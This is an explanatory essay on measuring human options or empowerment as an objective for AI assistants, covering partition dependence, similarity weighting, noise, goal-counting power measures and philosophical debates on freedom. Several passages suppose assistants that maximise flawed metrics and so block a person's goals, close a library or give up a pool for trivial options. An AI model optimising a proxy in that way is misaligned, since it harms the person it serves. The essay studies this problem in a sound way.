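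When similarities are calculated from distances using $e^{-\theta d}$, the units of distance matter too. With $\theta=1$, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to distances of about 0.105 and 2.30. Changing the units from metres to centimetres would multiply every distance by 100. If $\theta$ stayed the same, the similarities between different options would fall almost to zero, and the café and mixed sets would score 5.00 and 3.00, their plain counts. If we instead divided every distance by 1,000, both sets would score about 1.00.

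Dowden proposes excluding this with an axiom that multiplying all distances by the same number must never change a ranking. Weitzman's measure satisfies the axiom, because every score changes by the same factor, but magnitude and maximum diversity with a fixed $\theta$ do not. A designer could set $\theta$ by choosing two options that should count as half alike, which replaces an arbitrary unit with a judgement that other people can examine. Willerton instead plots the score over a range of scales. For the free afternoon, such a plot would show the mixed set scoring higher until the distances are about 17 times as large as those assumed here.

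## How the count depends on where outcomes are divided

Similarity figures apply to an existing list of options, but the mixed set has no single correct list. It contains three options if the library counts as one place, and six if each of its four desks counts separately. A partition divides all outcomes into non-overlapping kinds, each treated as one option. Partition dependence is a change in the count caused only by dividing the same outcomes differently.

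### Four desks in the library

Listing the desks separately raises the plain count from 3 to 6, a gain of $\log_2 6-\log_2 3$, or exactly 1 bit. The person can do nothing new, because they could already sit at any of the desks. But the ranking of the two sets of bookings has reversed, since the café set's five tables are more than three venues but fewer than six places.

The longer list also changes what an assistant would protect. With three options, losing any one removes 0.58 bits. With six, losing the pool removes 0.26 bits and losing the library removes 1.58, so the assistant would give up the pool, and several more places like it, before giving up the library.

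One solution is to keep the library's total weight at one third and divide it equally among the four desks, so each gets one twelfth. We can see from the Hill numbers how much this helps.

| Division of the three venues | $q=0$ | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | very large $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three venues, 1/3 each | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Library split, all six options equal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Library split, its total weight still 1/3 | 6 | 4.76 | 4 | 3 |
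| Every venue split into four, 1/12 each | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The figure of 4.76 comes from the chain rule for entropy. Suppose kind $i$ has weight $p_i$, and we divide it into parts with shares $r_{ij}$ that add up to one. Each part then has weight $p_i r_{ij}$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the entropy of the finer list separates into two terms:

$$-\sum_{i,j}p_i r_{ij}\log_2(p_i r_{ij})=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i+\sum_i p_i\Big(-\sum_j r_{ij}\log_2 r_{ij}\Big)$$

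The first term is the entropy of the original list. The second is the entropy within each kind, multiplied by that kind's weight. Four equally weighted desks have an entropy of 2 bits, and the library's weight is one third, so the split adds two thirds of a bit. The total is about 2.25 bits, which gives a count of $2^{2.25}$, or about 4.76. At $q=2$, the sum of the squared weights is $1/9+1/9+4/144=1/4$, and the count is its reciprocal, 4.

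The chain rule also explains why the plain count gains a full bit. With six equal weights, the library has two thirds of the total, so the desks add $\frac23\times2=\frac43$ bits. The weights of the three venues become less even, which removes one third of a bit.

A higher $q$ limits the effect of splitting one venue. If we split the library into $k$ desks and keep its total weight fixed, the score at $q=1$ is $3k^{1/3}$, which grows without limit, but the score at $q=2$ is $9k/(2k+1)$, which stays below 4.5. No value of $q$ helps if we split every venue equally. Fixing the library's weight also assumes what we were trying to decide, because someone must already have judged that the library is one kind of place and deserves as much weight as the pool.

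### Splitting species

Biologists have the same disagreement about species, between "lumpers", who prefer a few broad ones, and "splitters", who prefer many narrow ones. In March 2007 the World Wildlife Fund announced a new species of clouded leopard from Borneo and Sumatra. Meiri and Mace (2007), in *New Taxonomy and the Origin of Species*, point out that Cuvier had described the animal in 1823. Later biologists reclassified it as a subspecies of the mainland clouded leopard, then made it a species again after studying its anatomy and genes.

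The number of recognised mammal species rose from 4,659 in 1993 to 5,418 in 2005, an increase of 16%. Meiri and Mace see the leopard as typical of a trend towards promoting known subspecies to full species, which some biologists call taxonomic inflation. They worry that promotions based on poor evidence could divert conservation money from other species.

The count of birds depends even more on the definition. The biological species concept groups populations into one species if they can interbreed, while a phylogenetic concept counts each distinguishable lineage as a species. *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?* uses a phylogenetic concept and estimates that research on the evolutionary history of birds had left out about half of the world's species, so adopting that concept would roughly double the count.

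A single list can use different definitions of a species. *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List* examines the main international list of threatened species. The list's bird specialists accept criteria that amount to the biological species concept, while some of its mammal specialists use a phylogenetic concept, which has tended to produce more species.

It is less clear whether splitting species distorts conservation. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* explains that each new species has a smaller population or range than the original species, which may raise its official threat level. But the Red List study cites analyses of birds and primates in which splitting did not necessarily increase the number of threatened species, and another study that found otherwise.

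*Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation* rejects the claim that groups heavily split into species get too much money. It notes that fishes make up 11% of the species protected under the US Endangered Species Act but receive 61% of government funding. Funding therefore doesn't simply follow the number of species, but these figures don't show how a group's funding changes when biologists split it into more species.

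Microbes often have no established list of species. Leinster explains that biologists have isolated and classified only a fraction of the microbes in the human gut. Researchers therefore sort DNA sequences into artificial groups with clustering algorithms, which Leinster calls "somewhat arbitrary". A common convention puts sequences of a marker gene in the same group if they are at least 97% identical. Four sequences that are all 98% identical to each other count as one kind at this threshold, but as four at a threshold of 99%.

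Finer groups are sometimes better. *The Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index as a Criterion for Sub-Clustering* (Chambon and Fraix-Burnet, 2025) discusses an image of the galaxy NGC 1068 in which every point has its own spectrum of light. An algorithm sorted the spectra into 16 clusters. One cluster included two large regions that should be lit by different physical processes, so the researchers ran the algorithm again on that cluster alone. It produced 22 smaller clusters, which separated the galaxy's nucleus from the other regions. These replaced the original cluster, raising the count for the same image from 16 kinds of spectrum to 37.

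### How a list changes people's judgements

A designer can't avoid these arguments by asking people how likely they are to want each option and using the answers as weights, because the answers also depend on the list. In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's probability estimates are biased towards giving every category on the list an equal share.

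Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe the study that used experts. The participants were members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study methods for making decisions, including how to elicit probabilities. They estimated how many members the society would have in five years by dividing the probability among five ranges. Half of the participants saw a different set of ranges from the other half.

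| | Ranges on the list | Categories above 1,000 | Median probability of more than 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | Up to 400; three steps of 200 from there to 1,000; anything higher | 1 of 5 | 12% |
| Other half | Up to 1,000; three steps of 200 from there to 1,600; anything higher | 4 of 5 | 27% |

Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability, an "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little. The ignorance prior for more than 1,000 members was 20% in one half and 80% in the other. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a weighted mix of a prior and the person's actual support for the event. If both halves held the same underlying belief of about 9%, giving that belief three quarters of the weight and the ignorance prior one quarter reproduces both medians.

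An older explanation was that naming a possibility makes it easier to imagine. Fox and Clemen tested this by asking which business school would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Reminding people that "a school other than Wharton" could be Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford or another school did not raise the probability they gave it, but giving each of those schools its own line did.

The bias decreased when people knew more about the subject, and a closely related effect was weaker in later work. In an experiment on this effect by Fox and Rottenstreich, the median student gave a 30% chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, but only 15% when asked whether the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The first wording brings to mind two outcomes, yes or no, while the second brings to mind seven possible days. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment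 under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. They found a smaller effect in most of the judgement questions, but no consistent support for it in the study where people chose between two options. The evidence is therefore stronger for stated probabilities than for decisions.

In the free afternoon example, this bias undermines the plan of fixing the library's total weight. Suppose someone would go to each venue a third of the time, but relies on the list as much as the experts did in the calculation above. If the form lists the café, the pool and four desks, the library's total is $0.25\times\frac46+0.75\times\frac13$, or about 42%. The effective number at $q=1$ is then about 5.27 instead of 4.76.

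Lists can also differ in which feature they divide outcomes by, such as cuisine or type of meat, without one being finer than the other. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb imagine three students with the same tastes, each buying 12 frozen dinners from a choice of chicken parmesan, beef ravioli and Szechwan beef. A student who spreads the purchases evenly over the dishes buys four of each. One who spreads them evenly over Italian and Chinese food buys six Szechwan beefs, and one who spreads them evenly over chicken and beef buys six chicken parmesans.

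### Noise sets the grain

An AI's world model divides outcomes even if nobody lists them. If positions vary continuously, someone who can stand anywhere on a one-metre strip can reach infinitely many points, and so can someone with a hundred-metre strip. Du and colleagues therefore say that counting distinct states "becomes meaningless" in continuous spaces.

A designer can restore the count by dividing space into a grid, but the size of its cells can decide which situation ranks higher. A one-metre grid divides a narrow path 100 metres long into 100 places and a courtyard measuring 5 metres by 5 into 25. The ranking reverses at a cell width of 25 centimetres, and a ten-centimetre grid gives the path 1,000 places and the courtyard 2,500.

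Empowerment can do without a grid if outcomes are noisy. Suppose a person can choose any point on a strip of length $L$, and the position that the AI records differs from the chosen one by a random error, spread evenly over a width $w$. The recorded positions cover a length of $L+w$, so their entropy is at most $\log_2(L+w)$. Once we know which point the person chose, the remaining entropy is $\log_2 w$. Empowerment is the greatest possible difference between the two:

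$$\mathcal{E}=\log_2\frac{L+w}{w}=\log_2\left(\frac{L}{w}+1\right)$$

This is exact when $L/w$ is a whole number, because the person can then choose among $L/w+1$ points that are $w$ apart, and the errors never make two of them look the same. On a one-metre strip with an error 25 centimetres wide, there are 5 points and the empowerment is 2.32 bits, the same as for the five café tables. With an error 10 centimetres wide, there are 11 points and the empowerment is 3.46 bits, and with no error it is infinite.

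The formula gives the same result whatever causes the error. $w$ measures a real limit on what the person can do if the error comes from their shaking hand, but only a limit of the AI's camera if it comes from a blurred image. A sharper camera could therefore add more than one bit to the person's calculated empowerment without making them able to do anything more.

Even when the noise comes from the person, it may divide outcomes much more finely than their goals require. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* notes that people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust is. It gives an example with four goals, seven switches that are irrelevant to all of them, and three time steps. One robot blocks every goal but lets the person flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which allows $8^3=512$ histories,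 or 9 bits. Another robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they want, which allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore act like the first robot.

### When spread replaces the count

In *Lunar Lander*, Du and colleagues used the variance of the simulated final states, which is their average squared distance from the mean, as a quick proxy for empowerment. Variance doesn't require a grid, but it measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are.

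Suppose positions run from 0 to 1. If half of the outcomes are at 0 and half are at 1, every outcome is 0.5 from the mean, and the variance is $0.5^2=0.25$. If the outcomes are spread evenly over the whole interval, the variance is

$$\int_0^1\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2dx=\tfrac1{12}\approx0.083$$

So a person who can reach only the two ends scores three times as high as one who can go anywhere. With an error 0.1 wide, their empowerments would be 1 bit and 3.46 bits, which reverses the ranking.

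Now suppose the café and the pool are at opposite ends of a one-kilometre street, and the person is equally likely to visit each open place. With only these two open, the variance of the person's location is 0.25. Opening the library halfway between them lowers it to about 0.17, so an assistant that maximised variance would have a reason to keep the library closed.

Du and colleagues describe variance as a coarse substitute for empowerment that assumes noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the differences between outcomes. When the distribution of outcomes also keeps the same shape, such as a bell curve, more variance means more empowerment. For a swinging pendulum, they found that variance, like empowerment, was highest at the upright position.

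They also tried the substitute in the grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and it did fairly well.

| Starting position | Counting distinct situations | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 100%, 4.8 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
| Corner | 100%, 5.24 steps | 99%, 8.79 steps |

Each entry gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials. Using variance made the person about 40% slower from the centre and 68% slower from a corner. Du and colleagues attribute the drop in the success rate to the inaccurate measure, which occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

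### Goals that come in many versions

Heitzig and Potham count attainable goals instead of states, so their measure depends on how finely someone divides the goals. They warn that a list of goals can distort the result, by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals are much broader or come in many more variations than others. If the person is certain to get whichever desk they choose, replacing the goal of being in the library with one goal for each of its four desks again raises their power by one bit.

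When desks aren't always free, splitting the goal can raise or lower the score, because there are more goals but each is harder to attain, just as each part of a split species has a smaller population. Suppose each of four desks is free on half of all afternoons, independently of the others. The single goal of getting any desk is attained 15 times in 16, so it counts as $(15/16)^2$, or about 0.88 effective goals at $\zeta=2$. Four separate goals, one for each desk, count as $4\times0.5^2=1$, so splitting raises the score. If each desk is free on only a quarter of afternoons, the single goal counts as about 0.47 and the four separate goals as 0.25, so splitting lowers it.

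*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses an earlier version of the measure, in which a goal can be any suitable set of states the person might want to reach. Someone could try to avoid choosing among these sets by including them all, but the count would still depend on how outcomes are divided. For example, three venues form seven non-empty sets, and closing the pool makes the set containing only the pool unattainable, a loss of 0.22 bits. If the library counts as four desks, there are six outcomes and 63 sets. Closing the pool still makes one set unattainable, but the loss is only 0.02 bits.

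Heitzig and Potham's own suggestion is to make every state in the world model a possible goal. In a model where the possible futures branch like a tree, the effective number of goals $X(s)$ then has a simple formula:

$$X(s)=1+\gamma^{\zeta}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)^{\zeta}\,X(s')$$

Here $P(s'\mid s)$ is the chance that a person in state $s$ who wants $s'$ next gets there, $\gamma$ discounts for delay, and the 1 stands for the state they are already in. The AI can calculate $X$ by working backwards from the final states, without going through a separate list of goals.

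If every move is certain and we ignore the discount, $X$ is the number of states in the tree, so it depends on how we divide the afternoon into states.

| States in the model | $X$ at home | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Home, café, library, pool | 4 | 2 bits |
| Home, café, four desks, pool | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Home, café, library, then four desks, pool | 8 | 3 bits |

The count depends on how finely time is divided too, because recording the walk to the pool in more stages adds states. Heitzig and Potham also allow the formula in models where several routes lead to the same state, but there it counts each route as a separate goal. Walking to the library and taking the bus there would then count as two goals.

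The remedy prevents someone from adding versions of a favourite goal without changing the rest of the model. The model also has to make predictions, which limits how far a designer can merge states. A model that treated an open pool and a closed one as the same state would often be wrong about where the person could swim. But splitting the library into desks doesn't make the predictions any worse, so requiring accuracy doesn't stop a designer from dividing states too finely. Heitzig and Potham list the choice of the model's "level of granularity" among the things that could go wrong.

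### Does similarity weighting solve the problem?

If similar options count for less, splitting the library should matter less. We can test this with maximum diversity, which uses whatever weights give the highest score. As before, any two venues have a similarity of 0.1, so the three venues score 2.5. Each desk also has a similarity of 0.1 to the café and the pool, and we vary only the similarity between desks.

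| Similarity between desks | Library as one option | Library as four desks | Limit for endlessly many desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.50 | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.92 | 3.21 |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 10.00 |

This is a large improvement on the plain count, because splitting the library hardly affects the score if the desks are nearly alike, however many desks there are. Small disagreements about similarity also have small effects. Lowering the similarity between four desks from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the score only from 2.56 to 2.62. The score still depends somewhat on the partition, because splitting the library changes it unless the desks are exactly alike.

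The remaining change comes from an inconsistency in the similarity matrix. When the library is a single option, its similarity to itself is 1, which implies that any two visits to the library are the same. But if different desks have a similarity of 0.9, two desks picked at random have an average similarity of $(1+3\times0.9)/4=0.925$. If the library's similarity to itself is set to 0.925, the three-option list also gives 2.56, and the count no longer depends on the partition.

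The score at $q=2$ depends only on the average similarity between two outcomes picked at random, so we can calculate it without dividing the outcomes into kinds. Chambon and Fraix-Burnet use this to measure how diverse a cluster of spectra is before deciding whether to split it. Leinster similarly points out that, for gut microbes, we can apply a measure that includes similarity directly to the DNA sequences without clustering them first.

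But someone still has to supply the similarities between individual outcomes. Chambon and Fraix-Burnet calculate theirs from a distance and a scaling constant, and say that both depend on "the data and the perspective of the study". They also need a rule for when to stop splitting clusters. The score at $q=0$ rises with every split, so they check whether it rises by more than 30% and whether the scores at other values of $q$ fall. They describe the 30% threshold as a compromise between finding small clusters and dividing the data too finely.

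When similarities are calculated automatically, the count can again depend on how the AI records outcomes. Suppose each record has one field for the venue and four that apply only to library desks (lamp, socket, window and noise), and the similarity between two records halves with each field in which they differ. The café and the pool differ only in venue, so their similarity is 0.5. Two desks that differ in all four details have a similarity of about 0.06, so they count as far more different than the café and the pool.

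## Deciding which differences matter to the person

If a record of a person's options has one field for the venue and four for the details of a desk, a different lamp counts as much as a different venue, such as a swimming pool. Correcting this requires judging which differences matter. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether anyone can measure a person's freedom without such a judgement.

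### Traffic lights and religion

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that nobody can. *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985), which Taylor first published in 1979, discusses theories that define freedom as independence from interference by others. Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. The argument has five steps:

1. If freedom is only the absence of interference, and no act matters more than another, we compare two countries by adding up the acts that each one prevents.
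2. Traffic lights stop most Londoners several times a day, while few people worship in public more than once a week and many never do.
3. London's traffic lights therefore prevent more acts than Albania's ban on religion.
4. On this count, Albania is the freer country.
5. That is absurd, so we have to weigh each restriction by the importance of what it prevents, which requires a view of what matters in people's lives.

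The third step is open to doubt. A red light delays a driver by a minute, while a state that enforces a ban on religion also closes buildings, breaks up meetings and stops people from publishing or teaching. A more careful count might put Britain ahead. But Taylor needs only one case in which trivial restrictions outnumber a serious one, and such cases are easy to construct. For example, an assistant could give up the swimming pool to gain two more café tables.

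The last step relies on people finding the result absurd, but some evidence suggests that they judge freedom by the number of options more than Taylor did. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira et al) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, who compared sets of options open to others. A large majority ranked the sets by size when judging freedom, but people used a wide variety of rules when judging welfare. So the plain count may be close to what many people mean by "freedom". But an assistant is supposed to benefit someone, so the judgements about welfare are at least as relevant. A survey also has to present the options as a list, so the researchers have already decided what counts as one option.

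### Measuring physical change

Ian Carter has the best-known reply to Taylor. He rejects the objection that a second car adds too little freedom to count fully. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, he worries that a measure of overall freedom that depends on values makes it very hard to compare one person's freedom with another's. An assistant that adds a user's options to a bystander's would face the same difficulty, because weights taken from each person's own values have no common unit.

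Garnett's *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* explains Carter's alternative, which is to measure how much physical change a person can make to their surroundings. Carter argues that this measure reflects variety without anyone having to judge how varied the options are. A shop with 21 brands of washing powder need not give three times the freedom of a shop with seven. The first brand lets a person wash their clothes, and a second that works identically adds only the act of taking a different box off the shelf. Similarly, a second café table adds only sitting at that table, because the person could already drink coffee and meet a friend at the first.

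The philosopher Matthew Kramer pointed out that this conflicts with another part of Carter's theory, which counts combinations of acts that a person can perform together. Suppose someone has 100 garments to wash. If we count each act once, seven brands allow 107 acts and 21 brands allow 121, which is only 13% more. But if we count each combination of brand and garment, seven brands allow 700 and 21 brands allow 2,100, so the larger range offers three times the freedom. Carter kept the argument about variety and conceded that the formula was probably wrong.

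A state in an AI's model is a combination of details, such as being at table two with a coffee and a friend. Counting states therefore means counting everything a person can do in the café once for each table. Counting single acts would avoid the repetition, but someone would then have to decide that drinking coffee at table two and at table three are the same act.

Garnett raises another objection, which applies even if Carter repairs the formula. In Garnett's example, one restaurant offers fifty wines of different varieties and another offers fifty merlots. Drinking a chianti changes the physical world about as much as drinking a merlot does, so the two lists score the same on a physical measure, although the first is clearly more varied. To rule out the reply that a varied list leads to different opportunities later, Garnett imagines prisoners choosing a last drink before execution.

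In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, Carter (2004) distinguishes freedom from freedom of choice and suggests that the distinction may settle disputes about similar options. This could make the physical measure defensible as an account of freedom, but it would still be a poor objective for an assistant choosing between café tables and a pool, because the assistant's aim is to give the person a useful choice.

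### Variety depends on interests

If physical change doesn't capture variety, we need to sort options into categories. Garnett argues that categories for human action always reflect practical interests. Someone free to become a baseball pitcher or a poet seems freer than someone free to become a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position. But if we sorted careers by first letter, pitcher and poet would fall in the same category and shortstop in another. We don't sort them that way because a career's first letter doesn't matter to us.

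These judgements about variety are less contentious than judgements about value. In Garnett's example, two people can agree that a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than a choice between contraception and abortion, while disagreeing radically about which choice is more valuable. An assistant could therefore learn which differences people recognise, such as the difference between reading and swimming, without learning which option a particular person wants.

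Garnett concludes that a measure should combine the value of particular options, their variety, and their plain number. Variety protects against mistakes about value. If we are wrong that a blue car is the best way to travel, having a train available helps more than a red car. The plain number gives some protection against mistakes about the categories, since it gives every option at least a little weight. How much weight depends on how strong we think the reasons for staying neutral are, and Garnett leaves that to further philosophical argument.

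### Counting what someone might choose

The economist Amartya Sen holds that how free a person is depends on the options they have reason to value. On this view, three jobs someone would hate offer less freedom than three they would love. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, credits Sen with starting a large body of work that ranks sets of options by people's preferences, and explains the main difficulty with this approach.

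Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob gradually comes to prefer farming. Suppose we measure his freedom as one if his favourite of the two jobs is open to him and zero if it isn't. The closure lowers his score from one to zero if we use his original preferences, but the score is one both before and after if we use his new ones. An assistant scoring options by a person's new preferences could let a swimming pool close without lowering the score, provided the person stopped wanting to swim.

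Many economists have responded by using the preferences that a person could reasonably have. In the version Puppe and Xu describe, an option counts if at least one preference ranking in a reference set puts it first among the options being compared. The set could contain one person's rankings in different moods, the rankings of everyone in the person's society, or every ranking a reasonable person might hold. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* discusses such plural preferences under the name "effective freedom".

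To compare the café set with the mixed set, we combine their seven distinct bookings: five tables, the library and the pool. Suppose the reference set contains a reader, a swimmer and a coffee drinker who likes the window table best, and the mixed set includes that table. Then three bookings count, and the mixed set has all three while the café set has one. If each table is instead the favourite of a different coffee drinker, all seven bookings count, and the café set has five to the mixed set's three. The result is the same with a single coffee drinker who doesn't care where they sit, because all five tables tie for first place.

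The ranking can also be circular. Suppose all the coffee drinkers prefer the window table, but they disagree about which of three other tables is next best. Those three tables beat the library and the pool by 3 to 2, since each table is somebody's favourite when the window table isn't available. The library and the pool beat the window table alone by 2 to 1. But the window table beats the three other tables by 1 to 0, because nobody would choose any of them over it. An assistant that followed this rule could swap bookings endlessly and count every swap as an improvement. Puppe and Xu conclude from such results that a ranking needs more information than which options could come first.

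Costella defends using the person's actual preferences in a different way. Part of the value of an option is that the person can turn it down. Bob's decision to farm expresses more about him if he could have become a doctor, and this remains true after his preferences change. The defence is appealing, but Costella assumes that only options that differ meaningfully from the existing ones add this kind of value. Declining table four in favour of table three expresses very little. We therefore still need to know which differences are meaningful.

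### Adding up attributes

Nehring and Puppe make that judgement explicit by listing what the options have to offer and giving each attribute a value. The diversity of a set $S$ is

$$v(S)=\sum_{A\,:\,A\cap S\neq\varnothing}\lambda_A$$

An attribute $A$ is represented by the set of all options that have it, and $\lambda_A\ge0$ is its value. The diversity of $S$ is the sum of the values of every attribute that at least one option in $S$ has. Each attribute counts once, no matter how many options share it. For example, a whale and a rhinoceros are both mammals, so the diversity of the pair is the whale's value plus the rhinoceros's value, minus the value of "mammal", which both values include.

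The following weights are invented, but they show how the formula treats the free afternoon.

| Attribute | Which options have it | Weight | Café set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out of the house | All of them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee and company | Every table | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Books and quiet | Library | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Exercise | Pool | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Details of a particular table | One table each | 0.1 per table | 0.5 | 0.1 |
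| Total | | | 3.5 | 7.1 |

Adding the pool to the café set raises its score by 2, while a sixth table raises it by 0.1. The pool would add 3 for someone with no other bookings, because it would also get them out of the house. An option never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Adding an option also never lowers the score, so near-duplicates can't make a person seem worse off. But their small gains add up, and at 42 tables the café set would score higher than the mixed set.

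This method can detect losses that don't show up in pairwise similarities. Suppose options have four yes-or-no features: outdoors, exercise, company and food. A person can read alone in the library, eat at the café with a friend, or sit in the park with a friend. An assistant can add either a swim with a friend at an indoor pool or a meal alone in the park. With either addition, every two options in the set differ in exactly two features. Any measure based only on the number of differences between pairs therefore gives the two sets the same score. But only the set with the pool gives the person a chance to exercise. If having a feature and lacking it count as separate attributes, each worth 1, the set with the pool scores 8 and the other scores 7. The example adapts a geometric one by Nehring and Puppe.

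The formula also extends to unreliable options by multiplying each attribute's weight by the probability that the person can get it. If the person already has a gym booking that falls through half the time, the pool adds half the value of exercise. A measure based only on whether the person already had somewhere to exercise would give the pool no credit for exercise.

Weighting attributes can require many more judgements than setting distances. Any non-empty group of options could share an attribute, so $n$ options have $2^n-1$ possible attributes. Seven bookings have 127, compared with at most 42 distances, counting each direction separately. Nehring and Puppe reduce the number by allowing only attributes that fit a pattern. For example, four yes-or-no features give 16 possible options and 65,535 possible attributes, but only 81 if an attribute must require yes, require no or allow either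 for each feature. "Outdoors with company" fits this pattern, but "outdoors or with company" doesn't. A designer must still choose a weight for each attribute the pattern allows.

### The dilemma for an AI

To weight differences between options by what the person values, an assistant has to learn the person's values, and counting options was meant to avoid that. Without these weights, trivial differences count as much as important ones.

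A useful ranking may need very little information about values, which makes the dilemma less severe than it sounds. Suppose the details of each café table have weight $w$ instead of the 0.1 used above. The café set then scores $3+5w$ and the mixed set scores $7+w$, so the mixed set ranks higher whenever $w$ is below 1. The assistant only needs to know that the details of a café table matter less than half as much as exercise does. It can rank the sets without knowing the exact value of $w$ or whether the person wants coffee, books or exercise. The assumption about $w$ is safe for most people, but it may be badly wrong for someone who needs a table that a wheelchair can reach.

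How well an assistant can handle such cases depends on where its weights come from.

#### A broad prior

An assistant could spread its uncertainty over many possible goals, as side-effect penalties such as attainable utility preservation do. Nehring and Puppe note that their formula can represent the value of keeping options open. To interpret the weights this way, suppose the person will turn out to want exactly one attribute, with a probability proportional to its weight. Then $v(S)$ divided by the total weight of all attributes is the chance that the set $S$ contains what they want. The total weight in the example is 7.5, so the chance is 47% for the café set and 95% for the mixed set.

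Even a prior that spreads probability evenly is not neutral, because the result depends on which list of options it is spread over. If the person is equally likely to want each of the seven bookings and would accept only that one, the café set satisfies them 71% of the time and the mixed set 43%. If they are equally likely to want each of three activities and any table will do for coffee, the café set satisfies them 33% of the time and the mixed set 100%.

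An assistant that isn't sure which list is right can average the two results, weighted by its confidence in each list. The mixed set then ranks higher unless the assistant is more than 70% confident in the list of seven bookings. This seems better than picking one list, but the designer still has to choose which lists to include.

#### Categories from many people

Sara Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024) reviews studies in which people watch a scene and mark where one event ends and another begins. Viewers usually mark similar boundaries, in some cases even across cultures. But French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages describe motion.

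Shared categories would probably be good enough to separate a café from a pool, but they would serve people with unusual needs less well. Suppose step-free access to a table has a weight of 5 for 2% of people and 0.05 for everyone else. The average weight is about 0.15, so an assistant using it would treat the only accessible table as nearly worthless. Using the highest weight that anyone assigns would protect that table, but it would also protect trivial differences, because almost every difference matters to somebody. Garnett mentions collectors, for whom very similar items can become more valuable as the collection grows.

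The economist Robert Sugden makes a more general version of this objection. He argues that any measure of opportunity must divide options according to what people might normally want, so it is biased against originality. He concludes that no measure can fully capture a person's scope to develop their individuality. Garnett replies that we can use our reasons for valuing opportunity to decide which differences to measure, so measurement is possible and the remaining question is which measure is best. That reply works for choosing a public standard, but it is less help to a person whose interests the standard has missed. For that person, there needs to be some way to correct the assistant.

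#### Asking the person

A person can correct how an assistant groups options more easily than they can describe all their goals. For example, an assistant booking a table could ask whether the person cares which one they get, and whether they have any requirement that would make one table different from the others. The answer would still be useful on days when the person wanted something else.

More ambitious questions are less promising. One proposal defines reasonable preferences by starting from how the options rank under each of a person's deeper values or identities. Costella objects that people may not know these rankings, and that an outside observer would have trouble discovering them. People's stated probabilities also depend on how a form divides the possibilities, so if an assistant presents its own list of categories, the answers may reflect the assistant's assumptions.

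A person may also be unable to say how an option differs from the others because they know too little about it. *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices* (Arlegi and Dimitrov, 2005) proposes several rules for such cases. One counts only the options that the person knows enough about to evaluate. Another subtracts the number of unknown options from the number of known ones. Suppose someone knows the café and the library but has never been to the pool. Adding the pool leaves the score at 2 under the first rule and lowers it from 2 to 1 under the second.

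If the assistant explains what the pool is like, the score rises to 3 under both rules. Both rules therefore give the assistant a reason to inform people, unlike the plain count. But the second rule would also give the assistant a reason to remove the pool if explaining it took too much effort, so the assistant would tend to confine people to what they already know. Counting only known options seems safer, provided the assistant doesn't treat an unfamiliar option as worthless when deciding what to remove.

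#### Learning as evidence arrives

An assistant could start with shared categories and adjust the weights as it watches what the person does. This can go wrong because people can only choose what is available. Suppose the assistant starts by counting one visit to each of the three venues, as if they had already happened. The pool then closes for 30 afternoons, during which the person goes to the café 20 times and the library 10 times. If the assistant just adds up visits, the pool's share falls from 33% to 3%, although the person has never turned down a chance to swim.

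The assistant can avoid this mistake by learning about the pool only from afternoons when it was open. That wouldn't help with Bob, whose preferences really did change because of what was unavailable. To preserve his options, an assistant has to remember that medicine was once important to him, even if all the recent evidence suggests he prefers farming.

### Whose categories?

Aronowitz argues that a person's values are not fully separate from the categories in which they think. She models human decision-making as reinforcement learning, with a person's categories as the states. Asking people and watching them both assume that values and categories are separate, so that an assistant could learn one without the other.

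Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she instead asked whether to have something spicy, she might end up with a different lunch. Her old values still affect her choices through the way she divides up her options.

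A defender of the usual view could say that such divisions merely reflect values. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. If an engineer builds a robot to escape from hedge mazes, the engineer can fix the reward first, then work out which map of the maze leads to the best plans for the least computation. A robot that trims the hedges would instead need a map that records their height. In both cases the reward explains why the map is suitable, and the map adds nothing to what the robot values.

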